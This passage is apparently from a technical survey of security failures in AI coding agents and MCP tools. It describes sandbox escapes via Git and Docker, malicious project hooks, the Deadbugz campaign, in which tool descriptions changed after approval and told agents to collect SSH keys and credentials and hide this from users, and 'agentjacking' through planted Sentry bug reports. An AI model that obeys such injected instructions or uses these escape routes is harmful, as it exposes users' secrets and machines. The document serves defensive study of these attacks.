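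**Commands approved by name.** Codex CLI ran commands listed as safe outside the sandbox and without the user's approval. One was "git show", which normally displays information about a past change. In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) showed that with certain options it could also write an attacker's text to files, including the project's Git settings. Git would then start the attacker's program the next time the user compared versions of the code. In the demonstration, Codex asked for approval before using a download program but ran the Git command without asking.

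OpenAI's outside reviewers at Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports, could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel explained that a model that refuses nine times may comply on the tenth, and that nothing in Codex would then have stopped the attack. OpenAI agreed, rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10, and released a fix on 4 February 2026, four weeks after the report.

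Docker Desktop, a common program for running containers, relies on a background service with wide access to the machine. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) tested the sandboxes of Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI, which forbid everything by default. Once the user had turned on network access, none of them stopped the agent from contacting Docker's service. The agent could then have the service start a container with broad rights and use it to read and change the user's whole home directory. Strict limits on the agent's own process don't protect against a more powerful process that carries out the agent's requests.

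### How the vendors judged the reports

The three vendors disagreed about the Docker finding, although the attack was nearly identical on each product. Cursor rated it high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed the behavior was unintended but said it depended on the user's configuration, because Codex's current permissions deny access to such services unless the user explicitly allows it. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already covered the risk. The summary table in Cohen and colleagues lists the finding as fixed, which is true only of Cursor. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that three vendors had patched, but Pillar lists fixes from only two, Cursor and OpenAI.

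OpenAI's argument is a reasonable basis for ranking bugs, but it is less reassuring for users. Someone who turns on network access so an agent can download a library probably doesn't expect to put every file in their home directory at risk.

Google classified both Antigravity reports as "Other valid security vulnerabilities", then downgraded them because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. For the deny-list report, it said an attacker would need social engineering, or a user who trusted a repository containing an indirect prompt injection (one that arrives in material the agent reads). It also called both reports exceptional in quality.

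The downgrade makes some sense for the deny-list finding, given the settings it required. But programmers routinely work with unfamiliar repositories, and a sandbox is meant to protect them when the agent has already read something hostile. The other Antigravity attack bypassed Secure Mode and required only that the user restart the editor and reopen the project, which most developers do before long. SecurityWeek reported that in late February 2026 Google patched a comparable Antigravity vulnerability, found earlier by Pillar, that let an attacker bypass Secure Mode through indirect prompt injection.

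Pillar benefits commercially if people believe that sandboxes are not enough, but other researchers have found much the same. In their talk *Bad Vibes*, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026) of Palo Alto Networks, also a security company, counted more than 81 reports to makers of coding agents before they stopped counting. Thirteen were sandbox escapes, spread over Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They also found that approved commands usually run outside the sandbox, so the design that failed in Codex is common. In *Takedown*, an academic study from the Korean university KAIST, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents and got five of them to run arbitrary commands without the user's approval.

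### Claude Code and the trust prompt

When a user opens a new folder in Claude Code, it asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that took effect before the user had answered. In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and its settings file contains a hook. Claude Code read project settings at startup, so the hook ran before the question appeared.

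Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the folder before reading or running anything from the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration as they would a request from the internet. A stranger may have written the files, even though both actions feel local and therefore safe.

This fix takes little effort and seems to fully address repositories that arrive with a hostile hook. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on Cursor, because the agent wrote the hook mid-session, long after the user would have agreed to trust the folder. Check Point Research described a related weakness in an earlier version of Codex CLI, which tied trust to a settings file's location rather than its contents. An attacker could get a harmless entry approved and later replace it with a malicious one without triggering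 another approval prompt.

Malicious project folders were a problem for code editors before agents existed, and Lee and colleagues call them a well-known threat. Asking the user once, at the start, whether to trust the project was tolerable when the files changed mainly because the user changed them. When an agent is also changing the files, the project may be quite different an hour after the user answers.

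### Better lists and more approvals

The quickest fix is to add the missing file or command to a blocklist. Lisichkin objects that Antigravity already had such a list, and that developers will always forget some file that can start a program. Listing the permitted files instead is safer, but a coding agent has to be able to create new files, and it is hard to predict which of them another program will run. NVIDIA's advice that agents should never write to configuration files would have stopped the Cursor hook but not the fake Python interpreter, which was not a configuration file.

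Lists of commands can at least take arguments into account. *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's vulnerability database, says OpenAI fixed Codex by making it inspect the arguments and setting changes in a Git command and ask for approval unless the command only reads. The fix covers more than the one command Fogel reported, but it still depends on someone knowing what every option of a large program does. Fogel notes that taking Git off the safe list altogether would close the gap but lead to more prompts.

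Another proposal is to ask the user before a hook from the project runs. Cohen wants the prompt to name both the command and the file it came from, which is better than asking only whether the user trusts the folder. For Git, Cohen suggests ignoring a newly detected repository's settings until the user confirms it. These prompts would work best if they were rare, because people who see many of them stop reading them. It is also easy to approve a harmful hook that has an innocent name.

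### Running helper programs under the agent's limits

Cohen considers running hooks inside the agent's own sandbox a stronger fix, and Cohen and colleagues extend the idea to other helper programs where possible. An attacker then gains little by passing a command to a helper, because the helper can do no more than the agent could. This would probably have contained the Cursor hook, the false Python interpreter and the Git helper, without anyone having to predict which files were dangerous.

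Some helpers, however, need more access than the agent. A hook may exist to do something outside the project, such as notifying a colleague, and Docker's service can't work with only an agent's rights. An editor's maker also can't restrict programs that the editor doesn't start. In the Codex case, the attacker's program could run when the user typed an ordinary Git command in a separate terminal, where no Codex setting would have confined it.

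The alternative is to give the agent its own Docker service and keep it away from the host's. Docker argues that a container can't safely isolate an agent that needs its own Docker service, so it built a small virtual machine for the purpose. Docker is promoting its own product, but the reasoning is sound because a virtual machine doesn't share the host's kernel.

### Tracking who wrote a file

Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent. An editor could then run the user's own hooks as usual and hold back those the agent wrote. Pillar's product for developers' machines is based on this idea. It records what the agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it, and whether that program then ran something.

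macOS already does a simple version of this, and the Antigravity research shows how well it works. The system tags files that a sandboxed process creates, and the service that opens applications refuses to run a program with the tag. This blocked the obvious way out of Antigravity's sandbox. But Lisichkin got past it by building the program in a place that can't store such tags. Apple had tightened its rules in 2023 after another researcher used the same weakness, but Antigravity's permissive sandbox still let the agent do what the attack required.

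Tracking helps, but the sandbox must be strict enough to stop the agent from removing the tag. The tag also has to stay with the file during ordinary work. Git, for instance, does not store macOS tags, so if a colleague later downloads a file that an agent wrote, the downloaded copy would have no tag.

A larger problem is deciding how to use the information, because developers want to run most of what a coding agent writes. In a project where the agent has written nearly everything, a warning about agent-written files would appear constantly. The tag is much more useful when an editor applies it only to files that start programs automatically. Even then, it would not identify a hostile hook that came with the repository, so the record needs a separate category for the repository's original files.

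Recording an attack also doesn't stop it. Pillar says its method would have captured the sequence of events in all seven attacks without knowing the particular trick in advance. That would help an investigator a great deal, but by the time the record shows a program running, the program may already have copied the user's keys. Cohen and colleagues give no figures for how often the product raises false alarms or how quickly it reacts.

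### Moving the editor inside the boundary

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman advise running a coding agent in a container or virtual machine. If the editor, its extensions and Git all run inside with the agent, a hostile hook also runs inside and can reach only what is there. But files the agent writes can still be run on the host if the container or virtual machine shares the project folder with an editor there, as the office assistant's container does.

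## A tool that changed after it was approved: the Deadbugz campaign

Even when the agent, the editor and Git all run in a container, text from the agent's tools has to enter it. Some of that text describes the tools, and the model reads these descriptions before the agent calls any tool.

### How a description steers an agent

An agent program that connects to an MCP server first requests a list of tools. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), explains that the program then combines the name, description and argument schema of every available tool and presents them to the model. The model picks tools by reading that text. Each argument can have its own description, so an attacker can also hide instructions in the schema. MCP doesn't restrict the wording of any of this text.

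The model reads every tool's description when choosing one, so a description can steer the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated this by connecting two servers to Cursor. One was a trusted server that sent email, and the other offered a tool for adding numbers. The tool's description contained an instruction to address all email to the attacker. Cursor's agent followed this instruction even when the user named a different recipient.

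That post, from April 2025, coined the term "tool poisoning". In its other experiment, the adding tool had an extra argument, and the tool's description instructed the agent to read the user's SSH key and pass it in that argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid the key. An approved remote tool can also leak data, because its server receives every argument.

Invariant Labs also warned of "rug pulls", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Tool poisoning also occurs outside demonstrations. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a study that found it in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers.

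### Three ordinary calls

On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account opened 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added a remote MCP server to a project's configuration, four would have made Python run a hidden file on the developer's machine, and two would have added listings to directories. Pillar Security named the campaign Deadbugz, and *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes how the server worked.

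1. The agent program connects and requests the tool list. It receives two harmless descriptions, one for formatting text and one for summarizing it.
2. The agent uses the tools, which work properly. The server counts the calls from each client.
3. After the third call, the server answers further requests for the tool list with different text. The new text directs the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials, command history and similar files, and to hide this from the user. The server makes the same switch in its prompts, the reusable templates that MCP servers can also supply.

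The server's code contained both versions of the text from the start, so the operator didn't have to update the server to make it hostile. That code was public on GitHub.

The new description reached the model only if the agent program requested the tool list again. The server declared that its list could change, which signals compatible programs to refresh it, but not all of them do. In *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users reported that Cursor ignored notices of list changes in the middle of a session.

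Pillar named no victims. When it checked, nobody had merged any of the 23 pull requests through GitHub, and only four were still open. But a maintainer could have copied a change by hand, and anyone who had the server's address could have connected to it directly. The server's code included an option to notify its operator whenever a client connected or set off the trigger, so the operator may know whether any agent did either. Pillar established what the server sent but did not report any agent following the instructions. It treats a Bitcoin address in the hidden text as a marker of the campaign rather than as evidence of payments.

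Deadbugz is therefore good evidence that the method exists, but it provides no evidence of how often it succeeds. Fogel recounts an earlier case that got further. In 2025, a counterfeit MCP package called postmark-mcp gained users before an update made it secretly copy their outgoing email.

### Why one approval is not enough

Users approve the text a server sends when they review a tool, but the agent later works from whatever the server sends next. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) reports that agent programs often approve a tool by its name and do not compare the full definition again before each use. Even a careful reviewer may well miss the change in Deadbugz because their test ends before the fourth call.

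Rashidi describes this kind of failure as authorization "checked once and trusted forever" and compares it to an older class of flaw in which a file changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, although checking again immediately before use can remedy both.

About two weeks before the campaign, the July revision of MCP stopped tool lists from varying between connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification also forbids a server to change its list as a side effect of other requests, which is what Deadbugz did. A hostile server can ignore the rule, but an agent program that sees a list change after a few calls now has firmer grounds for refusing it. An attacker could get around even this by switching the text for everyone on a set date, since the specification still lets lists change over time.

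### Local and remote tools

Pinning a local tool to one version protects users from later malicious updates, if the pinned version is not itself malicious. Users cannot pin a remote tool, because its operator controls the code. Reading the Deadbugz source would have revealed the trigger, but users of a remote server cannot confirm that it runs the published code.

A remote server's domain can also pass to a new owner. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) covers a survey of 15,465 public MCP servers by the security company OX, which found that marketplaces did not vet them. Some were on expired domains. If a stranger registers one of these domains, agents that still have the address in their settings will connect to the stranger's server.

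Local tools have the opposite weakness, because they run as programs on the user's machine. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes two servers, found by the security company Apiiro, that were presented as a way for agents to check a user's points on cryptocurrency exchanges. Each server installed software that stole data and hijacked the clipboard as soon as the agent program started it. Approval prompts for tool calls were useless because the malware ran without a call, and pinning either server would only have kept the malware in place. The clipboard hijacker's wallets had received about $49,900 since February, though some of that may have come from people infected in other ways. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) notes that the malware ran on Windows.

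Pinning a legitimate tool also has a drawback, because the pinned version keeps its flaws. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install abandoned servers that appeared in their training data, including some with serious unpatched vulnerabilities.

Claude Cowork at first ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic says it later moved them to the host because they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, updates to the virtual machine broke the software they depended on, and some needed to work with programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats a local server like any other software a user might install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. The change didn't affect remote servers, which never ran on the user's machine.

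The reason about databases is hard to dispute. The other two are weaker grounds for moving every server, because a tool that only formats text needs nothing from the host. A malicious local server installed in Cowork now has access to the host because it no longer runs inside the virtual machine. The fake exchange tools would have done much less harm inside the virtual machine, because it runs Linux and has no access to most of the user's files.

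### A sound tool that returns hostile data

In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described an attack in which the tool itself was not malicious. The Sentry service collects error reports from software. Websites that use it publish a key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes, and anyone can use that key to submit a report.

In what Tenet calls "agentjacking", an attacker submits a fake error report to Sentry, with a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error and contains a command. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, treats the advice as genuine and runs the command with the developer's permissions. The command installs the attacker's package, which can collect cloud keys and access tokens.

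*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet's attacks succeeded 85% of the time across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also counted 2,388 organizations whose keys would accept a planted report. That number measures exposure, not break-ins, because an attack also requires an agent that reads Sentry and can run commands.

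Anthropic writes, "An audited connector isn't the same as audited data." Sentry's tool worked as described, and its description never changed, so vetting the tool again would have found nothing wrong.

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry agreed that the problem was real but refused a fundamental fix, calling the problem "technically not defensible". It did add a filter for one particular string, which an attacker could presumably reword. Sentry has a point, because it must accept crash reports from strangers' browsers and can't predict which sentence an agent will obey. But it could still mark the fields that outsiders can fill in, so that agent programs could handle them differently.

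Tenet, which sells security for agents, overstates its case when it claims that no existing control catches the attack. A container that held none of the developer's keys would have left the package little to steal, and a rule against unvetted packages would have stopped the installation.

### Fingerprints and repeated approval

The most direct defense against a changed description is for the agent program to detect the change. When the user approves a tool, the program computes a fingerprint of its definition, a short value that changes if the text does. It recomputes the fingerprint whenever the server sends its list of tools, and withholds a changed tool until the user approves the new text. Invariant Labs recommended such a check in 2025. Ten days later, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced the release of a scanner for poisoned and altered descriptions, though scanners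 also make mistakes.

Fingerprinting would have caught Deadbugz if the program had compared every list it received, not only the one at startup. The first altered list would not have matched, and the user would have seen a text formatter whose description included a request for SSH keys. The program would also have needed to fingerprint prompts, because the altered text in Pillar's published example arrived through one.

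Fogel recommends this defense, but developers of agent programs have been slow to add any checks on tool descriptions. Rashidi cites a test of seven well-known MCP clients, most of which had no static check for poisoned descriptions.

Honest developers also reword their tools' descriptions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Someone who has approved twenty harmless rewordings may well approve the hostile one. Highlighting the changed words would help, particularly in a long description.

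### Signed and versioned definitions

ETDI, the proposal by Bhatt and colleagues, adds proof of who wrote a definition. The tool's provider signs the name, description, schema, version and required permissions with a private key, and the agent program verifies the signature with the matching public key. Any change requires a new signed version, which the user must approve. If the content changes but the version number doesn't, the program treats the definition as tampered with and prompts the user to approve it again.

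The last two rules would have exposed Deadbugz, but they serve the same purpose as a fingerprint. The signature would have added little, since the operator could have signed both the harmless and the hostile text. Signatures are more useful against impostors, such as a counterfeit of a well-known company's tool. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" mainly to mean this kind of impersonation, which differs from Invariant Labs' use of the term.

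Neither method detects a change in a server's behavior if the tool's definition stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that begins to upload financial documents. To detect such changes, they propose including a fingerprint of the tool's programming interface in the signed definition, but a server could start keeping copies of whatever it receives without changing its interface.

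A valid signature doesn't make software safe. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a compromised package that carried valid proof of its origin and still harvested cloud credentials.

ETDI also needs tool providers and agent programs to adopt it together, and somebody has to manage the keys. MCP's published list of major and minor changes for July 2026 does not include signed tool definitions.

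### Trials on fake data and inspection of returned text

Anthropic continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory. It advises treating any other remote tool as untrusted and running it first on fake data, in a place where a hostile tool can do little damage. Deadbugz could have passed a short trial. A longer trial would have caught it if the tester had made at least three calls and then requested the tool list again. Pillar did something similar when it sent the server harmless text until the response changed. But another attacker could make the tool change only after fifty calls, or after a month.

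A trial can't protect against agentjacking, because the attacker may plant the false report long after the trial ends. Inspecting text as it arrives works better. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can use a small, fast classifier to examine returned text before the model reads it. This adds a delay, which Anthropic accepts because an attack may appear in a log made afterwards only as a successful, authorized call.

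Such a classifier would probably have recognized the Deadbugz text, which combined a request for credentials with an instruction to hide it. But it would have had to examine tool lists and prompts as well as results, because the results of the first three calls were harmless. Agentjacking is harder to recognize because developers expect a bug report to suggest commands, so the classifier has to distinguish a planted suggestion from a real one.

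### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. An agent that formats text does not need SSH keys, and if its container holds none, an agent following the Deadbugz instructions would find none. Least privilege would not have detected the attack, but it would have made the credential search harmless even if no one noticed that the tool had changed. Fogel similarly recommends that a fixed policy should govern credential access, outgoing mail and similar actions, whatever a tool's description contains.

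A coding agent that repairs errors is harder to restrict, since it has to read reports and run code. In a multi-agent application, the developer can divide this work between two agents. One reads the Sentry reports, cannot run commands, and passes on only the file and line where the error occurred. The other repairs the code in a container without cloud keys. The second agent loses some useful detail from the report, but the planted command never reaches the agent that could run it.

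Some attacks use only access that the agent needs. A mail agent has to send mail, so limiting its permissions would not have stopped the adding tool from redirecting messages in Invariant Labs' experiment. For such cases, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the program calls it. If the program displays the address, users can spot a wrong recipient more easily than most other problems in an approval prompt.

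## Scanning tools before installation: the OpenClaw skill registry

Registries can scan tools before anyone installs them, which would be the easiest point to stop a malicious one. ClawHub, the public registry where people share skills for OpenClaw, attaches the results of three automatic scanners to its listings. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested how reliable those results are.

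Human review could not have kept up with the registry, which grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days of spring 2026. In June, 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills whose text could be read, 58% mentioned running shell commands and 57% mentioned using the network, so a scanner that treated either ability as suspicious in itself would flag most of the registry.

### Three scanners against two reviewers

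ClawHub's LLM scanner has a language model judge each skill. Its static scanner examines the files without running them. VirusTotal, an outside service, collects verdicts from many companies' antivirus engines. All three gave a usable result for 61,990 listings, and they disagreed on 23,702 of those, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446. The LLM scanner was the only one to flag 15,874.

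Disagreement doesn't show which scanner is right, so Xiong and Zhang built a reference standard by hand. To make sure they read the same files the scanners had judged, they kept only listings whose latest version exactly matched an archived copy from March, which left 276 skills. They sampled 180 of these, including 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had.

Two experienced reviewers labelled each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their differences by discussion. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look into. A skill did not have to be malicious to be flagged, but having a powerful ability was not enough on its own. They flagged 69 skills and passed 111. The rates below are weighted so that the sample represents all 276 skills.

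| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 67.40% | 61.06% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 74.84% | 21.67% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 50.74% | 25.11% | 84.54% |

Precision is the share of a scanner's flags that the reviewers agreed with. Sensitivity is the share of reviewer-flagged skills that the scanner also flagged, and specificity is the share of reviewer-passed skills that it also passed. The static scanner rarely flags a skill the reviewers passed, but it misses nearly four in five of the skills they flagged. The LLM scanner catches far more of those but raises more false alarms. Its precision could plausibly be from 56% to 78%, and the static scanner's from 57% to 92%, so the study doesn't establish which is more precise.

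Using all three scanners together finds only slightly more of the skills that deserve a flag than using the LLM scanner alone. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged, or roughly 37 out of 154. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. Checking every skill that any scanner flagged would therefore have found about 65% of those 107, compared with 61% for the LLM scanner alone.

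The 276 skills may not be typical of the registry, because only skills unchanged since March were included. Two other reviewers might also have judged some of them differently. But a clean result from all three scanners is clearly weak evidence that a skill is safe.

### AgentTrap: scanners against deliberate attacks

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners specifically on malice, using 91 malicious skills and 50 harmless ones. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. Such a skill does the job the user asked for but also does something the user didn't ask for, such as sending a copy of a report to an extra recipient.

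| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, static rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, static rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench, with an LLM | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan, with an LLM | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own LLM judge | 80 | 2 |

Antivirus engines mostly search for known files, web addresses and byte patterns, while many of these attacks are instructions to an agent written in ordinary sentences. This helps explain VirusTotal's zero.

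The best result, 80 out of 91, came from a judge that Zhuang and colleagues built with a prompt based partly on attacks seen against OpenClaw. They also designed the test attacks, so they knew what to look for, and the judge would probably catch a smaller share of attacks designed by others.

The model doesn't reliably block attacks that a scanner misses. When agents used the malicious skills in tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code blocked 56 of the 91 attacks, but 33 succeeded. Against Kimi K2.6, which had only a basic set of tools, 75 succeeded.

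### How many skills are malicious

In February 2026, researchers at the security company Snyk analyzed 3,984 skills and confirmed by hand that 76 from ClawHub (1.9% of the skills analyzed) were malicious. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, describe skills that installed malware or stole credentials. The true share could be higher, because the team didn't have time to check every skill its detectors flagged. But the team counted renamed copies separately, and one attacker had produced more than 40 skills to the same pattern.

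The team reports that its most serious alerts caught 90 to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular ones. The 90 to 100% figure is nearly circular, because the team found the malicious skills by checking what its detectors had flagged. It therefore gives little information about the attacks the detectors missed.

Scanners flag far more skills than that. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) studied Skills.sh, a registry that links to skills on GitHub instead of storing them. Of its 62,219 skills, 12,004 (19.29%) had been flagged by at least one scanner. Of the 27,111 skills that the same five scanners had all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one of the five and 33 by all of them.

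Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners were misjudging skills by reading them in isolation. Instructions to read cloud credentials look alarming on their own but may be normal in a project for managing cloud servers. The researchers took 2,887 skills that two scanners had both rated as risky and had a language model compare each with the GitHub project around it. Only 15 still looked suspicious.

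That is probably too low. The model was given at most 100 lines from each of three project files, and an attacker can surround a malicious skill with a convincing project. Still, two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged them all benign, which suggests most of the alerts were false. The check costs about one cent per skill. It didn't cover ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project attached.

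Linking to GitHub creates its own security risk. The same team found 121 skills, on Skills.sh and another registry, that pointed to seven abandoned projects whose names anyone could register again. Whoever did so could replace the files behind a listing that had already passed its scans.

### The arithmetic of rarity

AgentTrap's judge caught 80 of 91 malicious skills (88%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 50 harmless ones (4%). Suppose a scanner with the same rates checks 10,000 skills, 1% of which are malicious. It would flag 88 of the 100 malicious skills and 396 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 18% of its 484 flags would be correct.

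This scanner is wrong about only 4% of harmless skills, yet more than four-fifths of its flags are wrong, because harmless skills outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1. In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

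The 1% share of malicious skills is an assumption, although Snyk's count suggests it is roughly right for ClawHub in early 2026. If 2% of skills were malicious, 31% of the flags would be correct, and if 0.1% were, only 2% would be. The scanner's rates also come from small samples. If it had wrongly flagged one harmless skill out of 50 instead of two, the share of correct flags would rise from 18% to 31%. With four wrong flags, that share would fall to 10%.

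A scanner like this would still be very useful for choosing which skills people should review. Reviewers would have 484 skills to check instead of 10,000, including 88 of the 100 malicious ones. It would be a poor basis for automatic blocking, because it would also remove 396 harmless skills. In either case, 12 malicious skills would stay in the registry, marked as clean.

The problem is smaller for a company that wants to install ten skills. It should expect less than one false alarm, and someone can read all the files.

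### Adding evidence from a sandbox

Harmless skills are so common that flagging fewer of them is the most effective way to make flags more trustworthy. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *The Devil Wears Markdown* by running each skill as well as reading it. They tested this approach on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

Cisco's scanner in its default configuration caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. If 1% of skills were malicious, fewer than 2% of the skills it flagged would be malicious. The scanner did worse with its optional language model turned on, in this case a small one, catching 68 malicious skills and wrongly flagging 40 harmless ones.

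In the researchers' own system, language models that read only the skill caught 54 and wrongly flagged 21. When the models were also given a record of an agent trying out each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, the system caught 63 and wrongly flagged 5. Adding the results of static rules raised the number caught to 68, still with 5 false alarms. Under the 1% assumption, about 9% of its flags would be right.

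That looks worse than AgentTrap's 18%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different skills. Cisco's static rules caught 29% of the malicious skills in AgentTrap, while Cisco's default scanner, which also works without a language model, caught 91% here. The studies may have configured the scanner differently, but a detection rate depends as much on the test as on the scanner.

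The sandbox can detect a malicious skill even if the attack fails. The agent is told to skip dangerous steps and record the instructions it refused, which count as evidence. But a skill that waits for a particular date or event may do nothing suspicious during a five-minute run.

The system is also slow. When the models reviewed a skill without other evidence, they took a median of more than five minutes on eight data-center GPUs. They were faster with other evidence, but the sandbox run that supplies much of it can take five minutes. At five minutes per skill, reviewing ClawHub's June listings one at a time would take more than seven months.

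### Accidental weaknesses in live MCP servers

An honest developer can also publish a dangerous tool. A registry should remove malicious tools, but developers can usually fix tools with accidental weaknesses, so a single count of both is hard to act on. Research on MCP servers has mostly measured accidental weaknesses.

In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 live MCP servers on the internet and tested 414 of them with requests designed to reveal flaws without doing damage (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). He found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. One server, for example, could apparently be made to contact an internal address at its cloud provider that can give out credentials. Padilla inferred this because the request took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a normal one.

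Of the 414 servers, 380 didn't use OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program limited access. Some of the 380 required a key or a fixed token instead, so not all of them were open to strangers. In the one scan that recorded open access, 106 of 464 servers let anybody call their tools.

Three days after that scan, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared, so a scan result can be out of date before anyone acts on it. Padilla also checked whether servers changed their tool descriptions, but his test compared the lists after only 30 seconds or a single call. It would probably have missed a server that, like Deadbugz, changes after the third call.

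### Tools that are dangerous in combination

Some weaknesses appear only when tools are combined. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The command tool refuses dangerous commands, such as those that delete files, but it checks only the command it receives, not the contents of a script that the command runs. An attacker can therefore have the agent write a forbidden command into a script with the first tool and run the script with the second. Several of Pillar's attacks on coding agents had the same structure.

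Ordinary code analysis doesn't detect this because neither tool calls the other. They are connected only when an agent uses them in sequence. Zha and colleagues therefore built SCAN-MCP, which looks for possible sequences.

1. It matches each tool to the code that carries it out.
2. A language model lists the untrusted inputs each tool accepts and the sensitive actions it can take.
3. For every pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether one could feed or enable the other. Fixed rules then keep chains of up to four tools that lead from an untrusted input to a sensitive action.
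4. The model drafts a demonstration of each suspected flaw, with an effect that a person can check for.

The system examined 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports of suspected flaws, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. For a sample of 100 servers, analysts tried to reproduce all 150 reports in a sandbox and succeeded with 124, including 19 of the 20 chains. They then ran the last tool in each of those 19 chains by itself, and it never produced the harmful effect, which is good evidence that the danger came from the combination of tools.

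However, the 19 chains came from only nine servers. None of the chains in the sample came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers produced 31% of all chain reports, so the accuracy of those reports is unknown. The system also misses flaws. With its filters off, it produced 44 more reports that the analysts confirmed, along with many more false ones. The researchers collected the servers between April and July 2025, so many will have changed since.

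In one chain, an agent using a popular browser tool opened an attacker's website, clicked the site's file-selection button, and uploaded a private file from the computer. Each step is a normal browser action. The vendor first called the report out of scope, then fixed the problem about two weeks later.

SCAN-MCP assumes that servers are honest, so it would not identify a malicious one. It also covers only tools on the same server, whereas a multi-agent application usually combines tools from several. Developers can do the same check by hand on the tools they select, asking which other tool will read, run or send on whatever each tool writes or fetches. The number of pairs grows quickly as tools are added, which is a good reason to give each agent few tools.

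### Running a tool with planted secrets

Another way to vet a tool is to run it and see where information goes. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, SandScope, that does this with markers like the canary string that Anthropic's staff put in their Slack thread. SandScope places distinctive strings in a test file, in the arguments of tool calls, and in environment variables, where programs often keep keys. It then calls the tools and searches their replies for these strings. A match proves that the tool passed that information to the model.

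The researchers tried SandScope on 91 popular MCP projects and got 35 to run. Most of the others failed to build or start. In a more thorough second test, 33 of the 35 ran again, and 12 of those returned at least one marker. Those 12 are not necessarily vulnerable. In one, a tool for inspecting the environment returned a planted value, as expected. In another, an error message repeated the argument that SandScope had sent.

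SandScope can detect a marker after simple changes such as base64 encoding, which represents data as text, but not after a tool has encrypted, compressed or reworded it. To avoid damage, it skips tools whose names suggest writing, deleting or running things, so the riskiest tools get the least testing.

A more serious limitation is that SandScope searches what a tool returns to the model, while a thief would rather send the data straight to a server. It records some signs of network activity but does not monitor all traffic. In a controlled test of 30 programs, it raised no false alarms but missed two programs that imitated malware contacting its operator, so it is better at finding careless tools than malicious ones. An egress limit that blocks and logs unexpected connections would catch some of what it misses.

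### Deriving a tool's effects from its code

A test run shows only what a tool did on that occasion. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026), Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University instead analyze a tool's code to find everything it could do, and then enforce limits on each call.

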